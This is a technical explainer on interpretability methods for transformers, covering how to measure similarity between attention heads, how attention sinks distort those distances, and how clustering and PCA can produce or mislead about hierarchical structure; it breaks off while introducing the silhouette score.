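# Clustering attention patterns and using principal component analysis to find hierarchical structure in transformers

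## Attention heads, hidden states and what counts as a hierarchy

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and revises those vectors in a series of layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and it now underlies chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure but not how the network arranges what it learns, so interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and how they compute it, have to look for that arrangement after training.

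One structure researchers look for in transformers is a hierarchy, in which categories, phrases or other groups sit inside larger ones. Two common tools are clustering, which sorts attention heads by how similarly they behave, and principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces hidden states to a few dimensions so they can be plotted. PCA was applied to hidden states before transformers existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mentions 1991 work by Elman, who used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network through a sentence, word by word. Both tools readily produce pictures that look like trees, so such a picture needs considerable further evidence before it counts as a finding about the model.

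### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. In the sentence "The owl saw a fish", each word can count as one token, but some words break into several. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, a transformer trained mainly to fill in masked words, using text in which about 8% of words were split this way.

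Each token starts as an embedding, a vector from a learned table. Vaswani and colleagues add position information to this vector because attention by itself ignores word order, so it could not distinguish "The owl saw a fish" from "A fish saw the owl". Their vectors have 512 numbers, while Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, use 32 in a small model of nested brackets.

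Every layer then makes two additions to every vector. The attention heads add material from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, adds something that it computes from that one vector alone. The result is the token's hidden state after that layer. Leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation) and trimming the notation, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give for position $i$ in layer $l$ is

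$$m_i = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h o_i^{h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i)$$

where $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state and $o_i^{h}$ is the output of head $h$. A hidden state is therefore a running total: the embedding plus every contribution from every head and MLP so far. After six layers the hidden state at "fish" can hold the word's identity, its position and whatever the heads have brought over from "saw" and "owl", all in the same few hundred numbers. Anyone who runs PCA on hidden states runs it on that mixture.

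The head's output takes a little more arithmetic. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the values with those weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t} e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

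Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the average back to the size of the hidden state. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with vector length. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which would slow training.

Suppose a head's query at "saw" gives scores of 0 for "The", 2 for "owl" and 1 for "saw". The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A model that generates text from left to right masks the later tokens "a" and "fish", so their weights are exactly 0. BERT uses the text on both sides and has no such mask. With these weights, the head's output at "saw" is mostly the value of "owl". The layer adds this output to the hidden state at "saw", which can then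 carry information about who did the seeing.

Repeating this for all five tokens gives a table of weights with five rows and five columns, in which each row sums to 1. This table is the head's attention pattern on the sentence. The head's matrices are fixed, but its pattern changes with each sentence, so comparing two heads by their patterns requires choosing some texts first. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a tiny value vector adds almost nothing. Some of the weight also goes to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one or a separator, that receive much of a head's attention even though their content doesn't warrant it.

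In the last step, the model predicts the next token. Every vocabulary item has an unembedding vector, and its inner product with the last hidden state is that item's score for coming next. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An item's unembedding vector is the same in every sentence, whereas a hidden state belongs to one occurrence of a token in one context. Researchers run PCA on both and can answer different questions with each.

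### What clustering and PCA do

Clustering sorts items into groups so that members of the same group are more alike than members of different groups, using a distance measure that the user supplies. Here the items are attention heads, and the measure compares their attention patterns over a sample of text. Some methods, such as k-means, divide the items once into a chosen number of groups. Hierarchical clustering merges the closest groups step by step and records the merges as a tree, called a dendrogram. It produces a tree for any set of items, even heads with nothing in common, because it keeps merging whatever groups remain.

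PCA describes a set of vectors using directions called principal components. The first is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component's explained variance is its share of the total variance. Researchers usually plot the vectors along the first two or three components. Friedman and colleagues point out that such a plot assumes the components with the most variance also hold the details that matter for the model's computation. The mathematics does not guarantee this, because a feature that varies little may still determine the prediction. The components also depend on the inputs, so sentences about birds may well yield different directions from computer code.

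### Three things called hierarchy

In an is-a hierarchy, the items are concepts. In an example from *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), owls come under birds, birds under animals and animals under organisms. Its is-a relations come from WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning. This hierarchy belongs to the vocabulary, so it stays the same whatever sentence "owl" appears in. Unembedding vectors don't change with the sentence either, which makes them a natural place to look for it.

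In a hierarchy of nested parts, the items are positions in a text. "A fish" is a phrase inside "saw a fish", which is a phrase inside the whole sentence. Brackets nest in the same way and are easier to study. Friedman and colleagues train models on Dyck languages, which are formal languages of correctly nested brackets of several types. They define the depth at any point as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In the sequence ([])[] the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. Every text has its own tree of parts, which can disagree completely with the tree of categories. "Owl" and "fish" are close in the category tree because both are animals, but they are far apart in the sentence's tree because "owl" is in the subject and "fish" is in the object, where its nearest neighbour is "a".

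Attention patterns contain parts of this second kind of tree. Vaswani and colleagues noted that many heads seemed to follow the structure of the sentence, and Clark and colleagues measured this in BERT. They treated the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical link. One head linked direct objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-offset rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left". Across all types of link, the best single head reached only 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. So the heads specialise in single relations, and no single head's pattern gives a full parse of the sentence.

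A hierarchy can also consist of groups within groups of heads. The version of BERT that Clark and colleagues examined has 12 layers of 12 heads, and these 144 heads might fall into a few broad families that divide into narrower ones. A tree of these families describes the organisation of the network, not anything in language. Nested families of heads and the ability to track phrases can each occur in a model without the other. Researchers who cluster heads are looking for this kind of hierarchy, even when the dendrogram looks like a taxonomy of animals or a diagram of a sentence.

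### Tree distance and the ultrametric condition

A tree is a set of nodes and edges in which exactly one path connects any two nodes. The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on that path. WordNet is not quite a tree, because a concept in it can have several parents. Nava and Wyart turn it into a tree by keeping only one parent for each concept.

A tree with four leaves is enough to show what makes trees special. Suppose "organism" branches into "animal" and "oak", "animal" into "bird" and "trout", and "bird" into "owl" and "robin". The path from "owl" to "robin" goes through "bird" and has two edges, while the path from "owl" to "oak" has four.

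A dendrogram measures closeness differently, by the height at which the branches of two items meet. Put "bird" at height 1, "animal" at 2 and "organism" at 3. Owl and robin then meet at 1, either of them meets trout at 2, and all three meet oak at 3. Heights like these obey the ultrametric condition: for any three items $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$d(x,z) \le \max\{d(x,y),\, d(y,z)\}$$

The condition means that among any three items, the two largest distances are equal. Owl and robin have to be equally far from oak, since each connects to oak only through "organism". Tree distance satisfies the condition when all the items are equally deep below the root, but may not otherwise. In the example, owl is three edges from trout, trout is three edges from oak, and owl is four edges from oak, so the two largest distances differ. A researcher who reports that some vectors "match a tree" has to state which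 of the two measures they match.

The table compares this tree with two arrangements that people could mistake for it. In the flat one, owl and robin form a group and everything outside it is equally far away. In the continuum, the four items are evenly spaced along a line in the order owl, robin, trout, oak.

| Pair | Tree distance | Height of merge in the tree | Flat clusters | Continuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
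| owl, robin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| owl, trout | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| robin, trout | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| owl, oak | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| robin, oak | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| trout, oak | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The flat clusters also pass the ultrametric test, so passing it does not establish nesting. They lack the middle level, because trout is no closer to owl than oak is. The continuum fails the test because the distances among owl, robin and trout are 1, 1 and 2. A test based on tree distance would not have ruled out the continuum, because four points in a row form a tree with no branches.

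Real distances between heads or hidden states never fit any of these columns exactly, so the question is how closely they fit each one. In the last column, three pairs tie for closest at distance 1. Hierarchical clustering still merges one of them and draws a dendrogram, so the order of its branches depends on the tie-break rule.

### In the data, in the vectors, in use

Suppose a plot of a model's vectors shows owl and robin side by side, trout nearby and oak far away. Someone could draw three conclusions from it. The first is that the data have a hierarchy, meaning that the texts themselves are organised this way. The second is that the vectors reflect the hierarchy, meaning that distances or directions among them match its tree structure. The third and strongest is that the model uses the hierarchy, meaning that its predictions depend on the arrangement of the vectors and would change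 predictably if someone altered it.

A tree-like arrangement in a model's vectors is not enough to show that the model has a mechanism for working with hierarchies. Nava and Wyart find that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text ("tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism"). They prove, for an idealised case, that such statistics are enough to make simple word vectors separate broad categories first and finer ones after. The same arrangement appears in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. They conclude that it need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their proof does not cover the training of transformers, and Gemma may still use the arrangement, whatever its origin.

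Philosophers of cognitive science have made the same distinction. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding argues that part of a language model represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can be wrong. To illustrate the third criterion, Harding describes BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation only makes sense if some internal state represents the word's class and can be wrong. In the owl example, the equivalent would be a hidden state that someone has shifted from the birds to the fish, causing the model to continue the text as if it were about a fish.

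Most of the evidence that hidden states can contain information the model doesn't use comes from probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from hidden states. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) states that a successful probe is no evidence for or against the model's use of the property, and that under some conditions probes beat chance even on labels that are linguistic noise. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a comparison by Voita and Titov in which a probe at one layer scored 91.9% on a control task, close to its 97.5% on the real task.

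PCA has one advantage over a probe here: it doesn't use the labels, so it cannot fit them. The researcher still chooses the words, the layer, the components to show and the colours of the dots, and any of these choices can bring out a tree that others would hide. By itself, a PCA plot can therefore support only the claim about the vectors, and only for the inputs and components shown. The claim about the data requires counts in the data, and the claim about use requires an intervention on the model. A dendrogram of heads supports even less. It is a tree whatever the data, so by itself it shows only which heads are more alike than others under the chosen measure.

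## Measuring how alike two attention heads are

A head's attention pattern changes with the text, so any measure of how alike two heads are depends on which texts researchers choose. It also depends on how they combine patterns of different sizes into one number for each pair of heads.

### Choosing the texts

Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads on 1000 random segments of Wikipedia, each at most 128 tokens long. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and Li, 2020) used 1000 samples from a question-answering dataset, and *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used up to 1000 samples from each of eight language tasks.

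The kind of text may well matter more than the number of texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Earlier work had described one of these heads as choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Another head was known for measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. On a sample without line breaks or dates, it would look like a head for joining split words.

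Bian and colleagues found much less dependence on the text in BERT. The distances between its heads were highly correlated from one task to another, and even 1000 sequences of random tokens gave similar distances. They suspect this is because BERT's input format adds the same special tokens to every text, and some heads give these tokens most of their attention. If so, the distances mostly compare how heads treat the special tokens. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test with random tokens, on StarCoder2, a family of models for program code. Few recognisable patterns remained, and a square motif that appeared on real Java files was gone. Measuring distances on random tokens is an easy way to check whether they depend on content.

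### Lengths, masks and averages

Two heads that read the same text produce patterns of the same size, so length is a problem only when researchers combine several texts. Katzy and colleagues cut every input to 256 tokens, which they list as a limitation because patterns may change with length. Guan and colleagues divide each text into 16 windows of equal size. The windows grow with the text's length, so a link between tokens five places apart falls in the third window of a 32-token text but in the first window of a 320-token text. Researchers can also compute a distance for each text and average the results, which requires no common length.

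Causal masking sets the weights on later tokens to 0, so the cells above the diagonal of an attention pattern contain no information. With 256 tokens, these cells make up 49.8% of the pattern, and they can make heads look more alike than they are. For example, suppose that in a text of three tokens, one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the current one. The Pearson correlation between their patterns is 0 over all nine cells but −0.33 over the six unmasked cells. Cosine similarity is 0.33 either way, because zeros add nothing to a dot product. Katzy and colleagues remove the upper triangle first.

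Comparing two heads' average patterns can also give a different result from comparing the heads on each text and averaging the distances. Suppose head A puts all its weight on the second token in one text and on the third in another, while head B does the reverse. Averaged over the two texts, both heads put 0.5 on each token, so the distance between their average patterns is zero, even though they attended to different tokens in each text. Averaging the two distances instead gives the largest possible value. Average patterns also preserve only behavior tied to position, because the cell for "seventh token attends to third" links different words in every text.

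Clark and colleagues therefore add up distances. Bian and colleagues do too, but they first average them over the tokens of each sentence so that long sentences don't count more. Guan and colleagues average before they compare, but they average features such as "weight on nearby tokens", which mean roughly the same thing in every text.

### Comparing weights directly

The measure that Clark and colleagues chose is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric comparison of two probability distributions. Each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so it counts as a distribution over tokens. For two rows $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$,

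$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_j p_j \log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac12\sum_j q_j \log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

The result is 0 bits for identical rows and 1 bit for rows that have no token in common. The distance between two heads is the sum of these results over all tokens in the data.

Under this measure, two heads are the same only if they give the same weights to the same tokens. The measure ignores how far apart the tokens are. A head that always attends to the previous token is 1 bit away from both a head that attends two places back and one that attends fifty places back.

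Another approach is to join the rows of each pattern into one long vector and compare the two vectors. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) uses the cosine similarity of these vectors to compare heads in a vision-language model with heads in its underlying language model, keeping only the rows for output tokens. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) defines the distance as $1-r$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation (the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean).

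The cosine of two flattened patterns depends mainly on the rows where the heads concentrate their attention on a few tokens. A row with all its weight on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens has a squared length of 0.01. The Jensen-Shannon sum instead gives every row the same maximum influence.

Bian and colleagues compared seven distances on BERT. Four compare attention patterns row by row: Jensen-Shannon, cosine, correlation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap of two distributions. The other three compare whole matrices. One of these, distance correlation, measures whether the rows of one pattern differ from each other in the same way as the rows of the other, so very different heads can count as the same. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the next. Within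 each head, every row points to a different token, so distance correlation treats the two heads as identical, apart from the ends of the text, while Jensen-Shannon treats them as maximally different.

Distances of the same type gave similar results in BERT, but the two types grouped its layers differently. The two types can even show opposite trends. Bian and colleagues trained models from scratch with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. As the rate rose from 0.2 to about 0.7, the heads became less alike by Jensen-Shannon but more alike by distance correlation. Calling a network's heads "redundant" therefore means little without naming the measure.

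### What attention sinks do to the distances

Attention sinks are a particular problem for row-by-row measures. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token. This token usually appears twice in a segment of 128 tokens, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. For example, in the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the weight on the separator also have very little effect on BERT's predictions.

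Suppose two heads produce these rows for the same token, where the first entry is the weight on the sink:

$$p = (0.90,\ 0.08,\ 0.01,\ 0.01), \qquad q = (0.90,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.08)$$

The heads prefer different tokens outside the sink, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.045 bits. If the researcher removes the first token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the rows become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the divergence rises tenfold to about 0.447 bits.

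The factor of ten comes from the 0.10 of weight that lies off the sink. Call the sink's weight $s$ and the rescaled rows $p'$ and $q'$. Both rows have the same $s$, so the sink's own term is $s\log_2(s/s) = 0$. For every other token, $p_j = (1-s)\,p'_j$, and the same holds for $q_j$ and $m_j$. The factor $1-s$ cancels inside the logarithm but remains in front of it, which gives

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = (1-s)\,\mathrm{JS}(p',q')$$

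Removing the sink thus multiplies the divergence by $1/(1-s)$, here $1/0.10 = 10$. Other measures react to the same two rows quite differently:

| Measure | Sink included | Sink removed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.045 | 0.447 | 10 |
| Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.211 | 0.669 | 3.2 |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.006 | 0.742 | 124 |
| 1 − Pearson correlation | 0.009 | 1.500 | 173 |

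The formula also means that two heads that both put 0.90 of their weight on the sink can differ by at most 0.10 bits, even if they put the rest on entirely different tokens. But $p$ differs by 0.531 bits from the row (0.10, 0.72, 0.09, 0.09), even though both divide their off-sink weight in the same proportions. If many rows look like this, a tree built from the raw distances will sort heads mainly by how much weight they put on the sink.

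Removing sinks also has drawbacks. The distance of 0.531 bits drops to zero, so a head that is idle most of the time can't be told apart from one that is always active. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If a head puts 0.999 on the sink, the remaining 0.001 is scaled up a thousandfold, and that row counts as much as any other. Weighting each row by its off-sink weight would reduce the noise, but when both heads have the same $s$, it restores the original divergence. It also isn't always clear which tokens to remove. BERT's later layers attend heavily to commas and full stops, which sometimes matter to the meaning.

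There is probably no neutral way to treat the attention sink when comparing heads. A researcher can compute the distances with and without the sink and see which groups appear both times, or record the weight on the sink as a separate feature and compare only the rest of the pattern.

### Hand-made features

A feature here is a number that summarises one aspect of a pattern. Clark and colleagues measured the average weight on the previous, current and next token, and on the special tokens. They also computed the entropy of each row, $-\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and largest when the weight is spread evenly. Four heads in BERT put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next. Some heads in the lower layers have such high entropy that they typically give no word more than 10% of their attention.

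Guan and colleagues describe each head with 21 features. Sixteen record the attention weight in the distance windows, one records the weight on the current token, and four record the weight on BERT's start token, the separator, the comma and the full stop. Two heads count as the same if they spread their weight over the same distances and put equal weight on those four tokens. Each window combines tokens before and after the current one, so a previous-token head and a next-token head get the same description, whereas Clark and colleagues' features distinguish them.

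Because the features don't refer to particular tokens, researchers can use them to compare heads across texts and even across models. But the features capture only behaviour that someone has already thought of. The induction score, for example, counts only exact repeats of a token. In a text of the form "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second A back to B, which helps the model predict that B will follow again. The score in Luger and colleagues is a head's average weight on such pairs. It misses a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does the same kind of matching on sounds, attending from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Anthropic's *headvis*, the code released with that work, includes the induction score, a previous-token score and entropy.

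Features can also describe what a head does with the tokens it attends to, which attention patterns don't show. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, computes a copying score over about 3000 proteins. The score measures whether a head's output makes the model more likely to predict the token that the head attends to most. A head that copies that token and a head that suppresses it may have identical attention patterns, in which case only a feature like this will separate them.

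### Features learned from images of attention

Katzy and colleagues replace the hand-made list with a trained network. They treat each attention pattern as a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels and divide it into square patches. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input, receives half of the patches and reconstructs the rest. To do this well, it has to learn which shapes are common in attention patterns. After training, its encoder turns each pattern into a vector of 512 numbers, which serve as the features.

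Attention sinks are a problem here too, because a few very bright pixels would dominate the reconstruction error. Katzy and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of every weight. In the example above, the gap between 0.90 and 0.08 is about ten times the gap between 0.08 and 0.01, but after taking logarithms the gaps are 2.42 and 2.08. An identical network trained without this step reconstructed the hidden patches badly. As a side effect, the logarithm also enlarges differences between weights that are all close to zero.

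The training set consisted of 72 million patterns from three sizes of StarCoder2, all from cases where the model had completed the Java code correctly. An autoencoder trained on one size also worked on the other two, with an error 7% to 40% higher than that of each size's own autoencoder.

With these features, two patterns count as the same if they look alike as whole images. Patterns with the same diagonal lines landed in one group even when the lines differed in position and brightness. Square motifs of different sizes landed in separate groups. Katzy and colleagues call this a general limitation of masked autoencoders, which process an image as a whole and not as a composition of smaller shapes. The published method also does not compare heads. Clustering all of a model's patterns together, up to 211 million of them, would have taken too much computation, so the team clustered the patterns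 of each head separately. Group 3 of one head therefore has no connection to group 3 of another. Comparing the heads would require a distance between their sets of vectors.

### Heads as clouds of points

*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* compares heads by their sets of attention patterns. It runs several language models on varied prompts, computes hand-made features for every attention pattern, normalises the features and applies PCA, so that each pattern becomes a point. The patterns from one head form a cloud of points, and the distance between two heads is a distance between their clouds. It uses these distances to place each head on a shared map.

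A cloud keeps the variation between texts that an average loses. For example, one head might put 0.5 of its weight on the sink in every text, while another puts 0 on it in half the texts and 1 in the rest. Both average 0.5, but the first head's cloud is a tight clump and the second's is two clumps far apart. The distance between clouds has to take their whole shape into account, because comparing only their centres would not distinguish these two heads.

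Unless the points in a cloud are labeled, you can't tell which text produced each one. Two heads that swap roles from text to text, like A and B earlier, can therefore have identical clouds even if their patterns differ on every text. Comparing clouds still works for checking whether two heads produce the same range of patterns, and it makes comparison possible between models that split text into different tokens. The average of text-by-text distances is better for finding heads that do the same thing on the same text.

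Normalisation and the choice of features also matter. If sixteen features describe distance and one describes entropy, and all have equal variance, distance will account for most of the measured difference between heads.

### Measures on the weights

A measure based on a head's learned matrices avoids the choice of texts altogether. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare two such measures. The older one is the Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021:

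$$\mathrm{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\lVert W'W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W$ combines the value and output matrices of an earlier head, and $W'$ can combine the query and key matrices of a later one. A high score suggests that the later head uses what the earlier head adds to the hidden state. The score depends heavily on the few directions in which the matrices are largest and can change markedly when researchers simplify the weights in a standard way before analysis.

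The Projection Kernel ignores size and compares only directions. In GPT-2 small, a hidden state has 768 numbers, but each head reads and writes within subspaces of only 64 dimensions. The kernel measures how far two of these subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The kernel is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Subspaces that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10. Two random subspaces score $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, on average, so a score of 5 is no evidence of a relationship.

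Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones a researcher would want to interpret, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly use both measures to describe how heads are connected, not how alike they are. In a small two-layer model, the Projection Kernel was high between previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, although their attention patterns look nothing alike. The scores are high because the induction head relies on what the previous-token heads write. Those heads add a record of the preceding token to each token's hidden state, which lets the induction head find the place after an earlier copy of the current token. Clustering by such scores would therefore group heads that work together rather than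 heads with similar attention patterns.

Comparing two heads' query subspaces, and separately their key subspaces, would come closer to comparing their attention patterns, because queries and keys determine the attention weights. But heads with identical query and key subspaces can still have different patterns, because they can pair the same directions differently. For example, a query about birds might match a key about birds in one head and a key about fish in the other.

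## Grouping attention heads and reading the resulting tree

Once every pair of heads has a distance, a clustering algorithm can sort the heads into groups. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, too many to compare by eye. All the algorithms below return groups even when the heads don't form natural groups, so the results need checking.

### Merging heads one pair at a time

Agglomerative clustering, the usual form of hierarchical clustering, starts with each head in its own group. It merges the two closest groups, records the distance between them as the height of the merge, and repeats until one group remains. The dendrogram shows each merge as a fork at the recorded height.

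After the first merge, the algorithm needs a distance between groups, which a linkage rule supplies. Single linkage uses the closest pair of heads with one head in each group, and complete linkage uses the farthest such pair. Average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs:

$$d(G,H) = \frac{1}{|G|\,|H|}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in H} d_{ij}$$

Ward's rule merges the two groups whose union adds least to the squared distances between the heads and their group's centre.

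For example, four heads A, B, C and D might have distances AB 0.10, CD 0.12, AC 0.40, AD 0.44, BC 0.42 and BD 0.46. Average linkage first merges A and B at 0.10. This pair is 0.41 from C and 0.45 from D, so C and D merge next, at 0.12. The two pairs then merge at 0.43, the mean of the four distances between them.

Now suppose the distances are AB 0.40, CD 0.41, AC 0.42, AD 0.43, BC 0.44 and BD 0.45. The algorithm merges the heads in the same order, but at heights of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.435. Without a height scale, the two trees would look the same. In the first example, the distance between the pairs is about four times the distance within each pair, while in the second it is less than 10% larger. Evidence that the heads form groups therefore comes from the merge heights.

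Even the tight pairs show only one level of grouping. Nested groups would require another gap between merge heights. For example, merges at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.43 could mean that C is close to A and B while D is far from all three.

Merge heights can also mislead. If four heads lie on a line at 0, 0.10, 0.21 and 0.33, there is no clear break between them, but average linkage merges them at heights of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.22, as if they formed two pairs. The last height is large because it averages all the distances between the two pairs, including the distance between the ends of the line. Single linkage uses only the shortest distance between groups, so it merges the heads at 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, which doesn't suggest a split. However, single linkage can join two real groups into one when a few heads lie between them.

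Researchers get groups from a dendrogram by cutting it at a chosen height. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* applied average linkage to the 20 top-ranked heads in each of 17 models and cut at a distance of 0.50, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50. The study notes that this does not guarantee that every pair in a group reaches that correlation. If the distances between heads A, B and C are 0.20 for AB, 0.35 for AC and 0.60 for BC, C joins A and B at 0.475, although B and C correlate at only 0.40. Complete linkage would keep C out. The study then compared the three largest groups with templates fixed beforehand, which is safer than inspecting the groups first and then naming them.

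### Comparing the tree with the original distances

The cophenetic distance between two heads is the height at which their branches meet. The cophenetic correlation is the Pearson correlation between these heights and the original distances over all pairs of heads. The tree keeps the tight pairs' distances of 0.10 and 0.12 and replaces the other four distances with 0.43, which gives a correlation of 0.99.

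| Four heads | Merge heights, single linkage | Merge heights, average linkage | Merge heights, complete linkage | Cophenetic correlation, average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight pairs | 0.10, 0.12, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.43 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Nearly equal distances | 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.435 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Row | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.22 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.33 | 0.63 |

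With average linkage, each height in the tree is the mean of the distances it replaces, so the squared correlation is the share of the distances' variance that the tree reproduces. That share is about 99% for the tight pairs, 71% for the nearly equal distances and 40% for the row.

The low value for the row is a warning that its tree distorts the distances. The 0.85 for the nearly equal distances is much less informative, because a correlation ignores scale. Dividing all the distances of the tight pairs by ten and adding 0.40 changes the merge heights to 0.410, 0.412 and 0.443, but the correlation remains 0.99. A high cophenetic correlation means that the tree fits whatever differences exist, even if they are too small to matter. It also doesn't distinguish nested clusters from flat ones, because both satisfy the ultrametric condition. Researchers therefore need to check the merge heights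 as well as the correlation.

### Sorting heads into a fixed number of groups

The k-means algorithm produces $k$ groups but no tree. It averages heads, so each head must be a list of features, and distances between heads aren't enough. It picks $k$ starting centres, assigns each head to the nearest one and moves each centre to the mean of its heads. It repeats the last two steps until no head changes group. The inertia, the sum of squared distances from the heads to their centres, never increases from one round to the next.

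For example, suppose four heads put 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 of their attention on the previous token, and the two starting centres are 0.05 and 0.10. In the first round, only the head at 0.05 joins the lower centre. The upper centre moves to 0.53, so the head at 0.10 switches to the lower group, and the centres settle at 0.075 and 0.75. Some starting centres can lead k-means to a poor solution, so researchers usually run it several times.

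Running k-means with increasing $k$ doesn't build a hierarchy. For example, if heads are spread evenly along a line, k-means divides them into halves for $k=2$ and thirds for $k=3$, and the middle third contains heads from both halves.

Spectral clustering starts from similarities between heads and treats them as the weights of links in a network. It looks for a division that cuts little weight. Simply minimising the cut tends to split off single heads. If similarity is 1 minus distance, separating the tight pairs AB and CD cuts links worth 2.28, while separating D from the rest cuts only 1.98. Spectral clustering corrects for this by dividing the cut by the size of each side:

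$$\mathrm{Ncut}(G,H) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(G,H)}{\mathrm{vol}(G)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(G,H)}{\mathrm{vol}(H)}$$

Here $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the sum of the similarities of each head in $G$ to all other heads. Dividing the heads into pairs now scores 1.12, which is better than the 1.32 for removing D because lower scores are better. The pairs also score better for the nearly equal distances, but only by 1.31 to 1.33.

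Many heads can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the algorithm solves an approximate version of the problem. It forms the matrix $I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each head's total similarity. The eigenvectors with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give every head $k$ coordinates, and k-means groups the heads by these coordinates. The correction for size penalises uneven groups, so spectral clustering may merge a small but distinct group of heads into a larger one.

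### How many groups, and how stable they are

Inertia can't choose $k$ by itself, because its minimum keeps falling until every head has its own group. Researchers therefore look for an elbow, the value of $k$ after which inertia falls much more slowly. Another guide is the silhouette score, which compares a head's mean distance to the rest of its own group, $a$, with its mean distance to the nearest other group, $b$:

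$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

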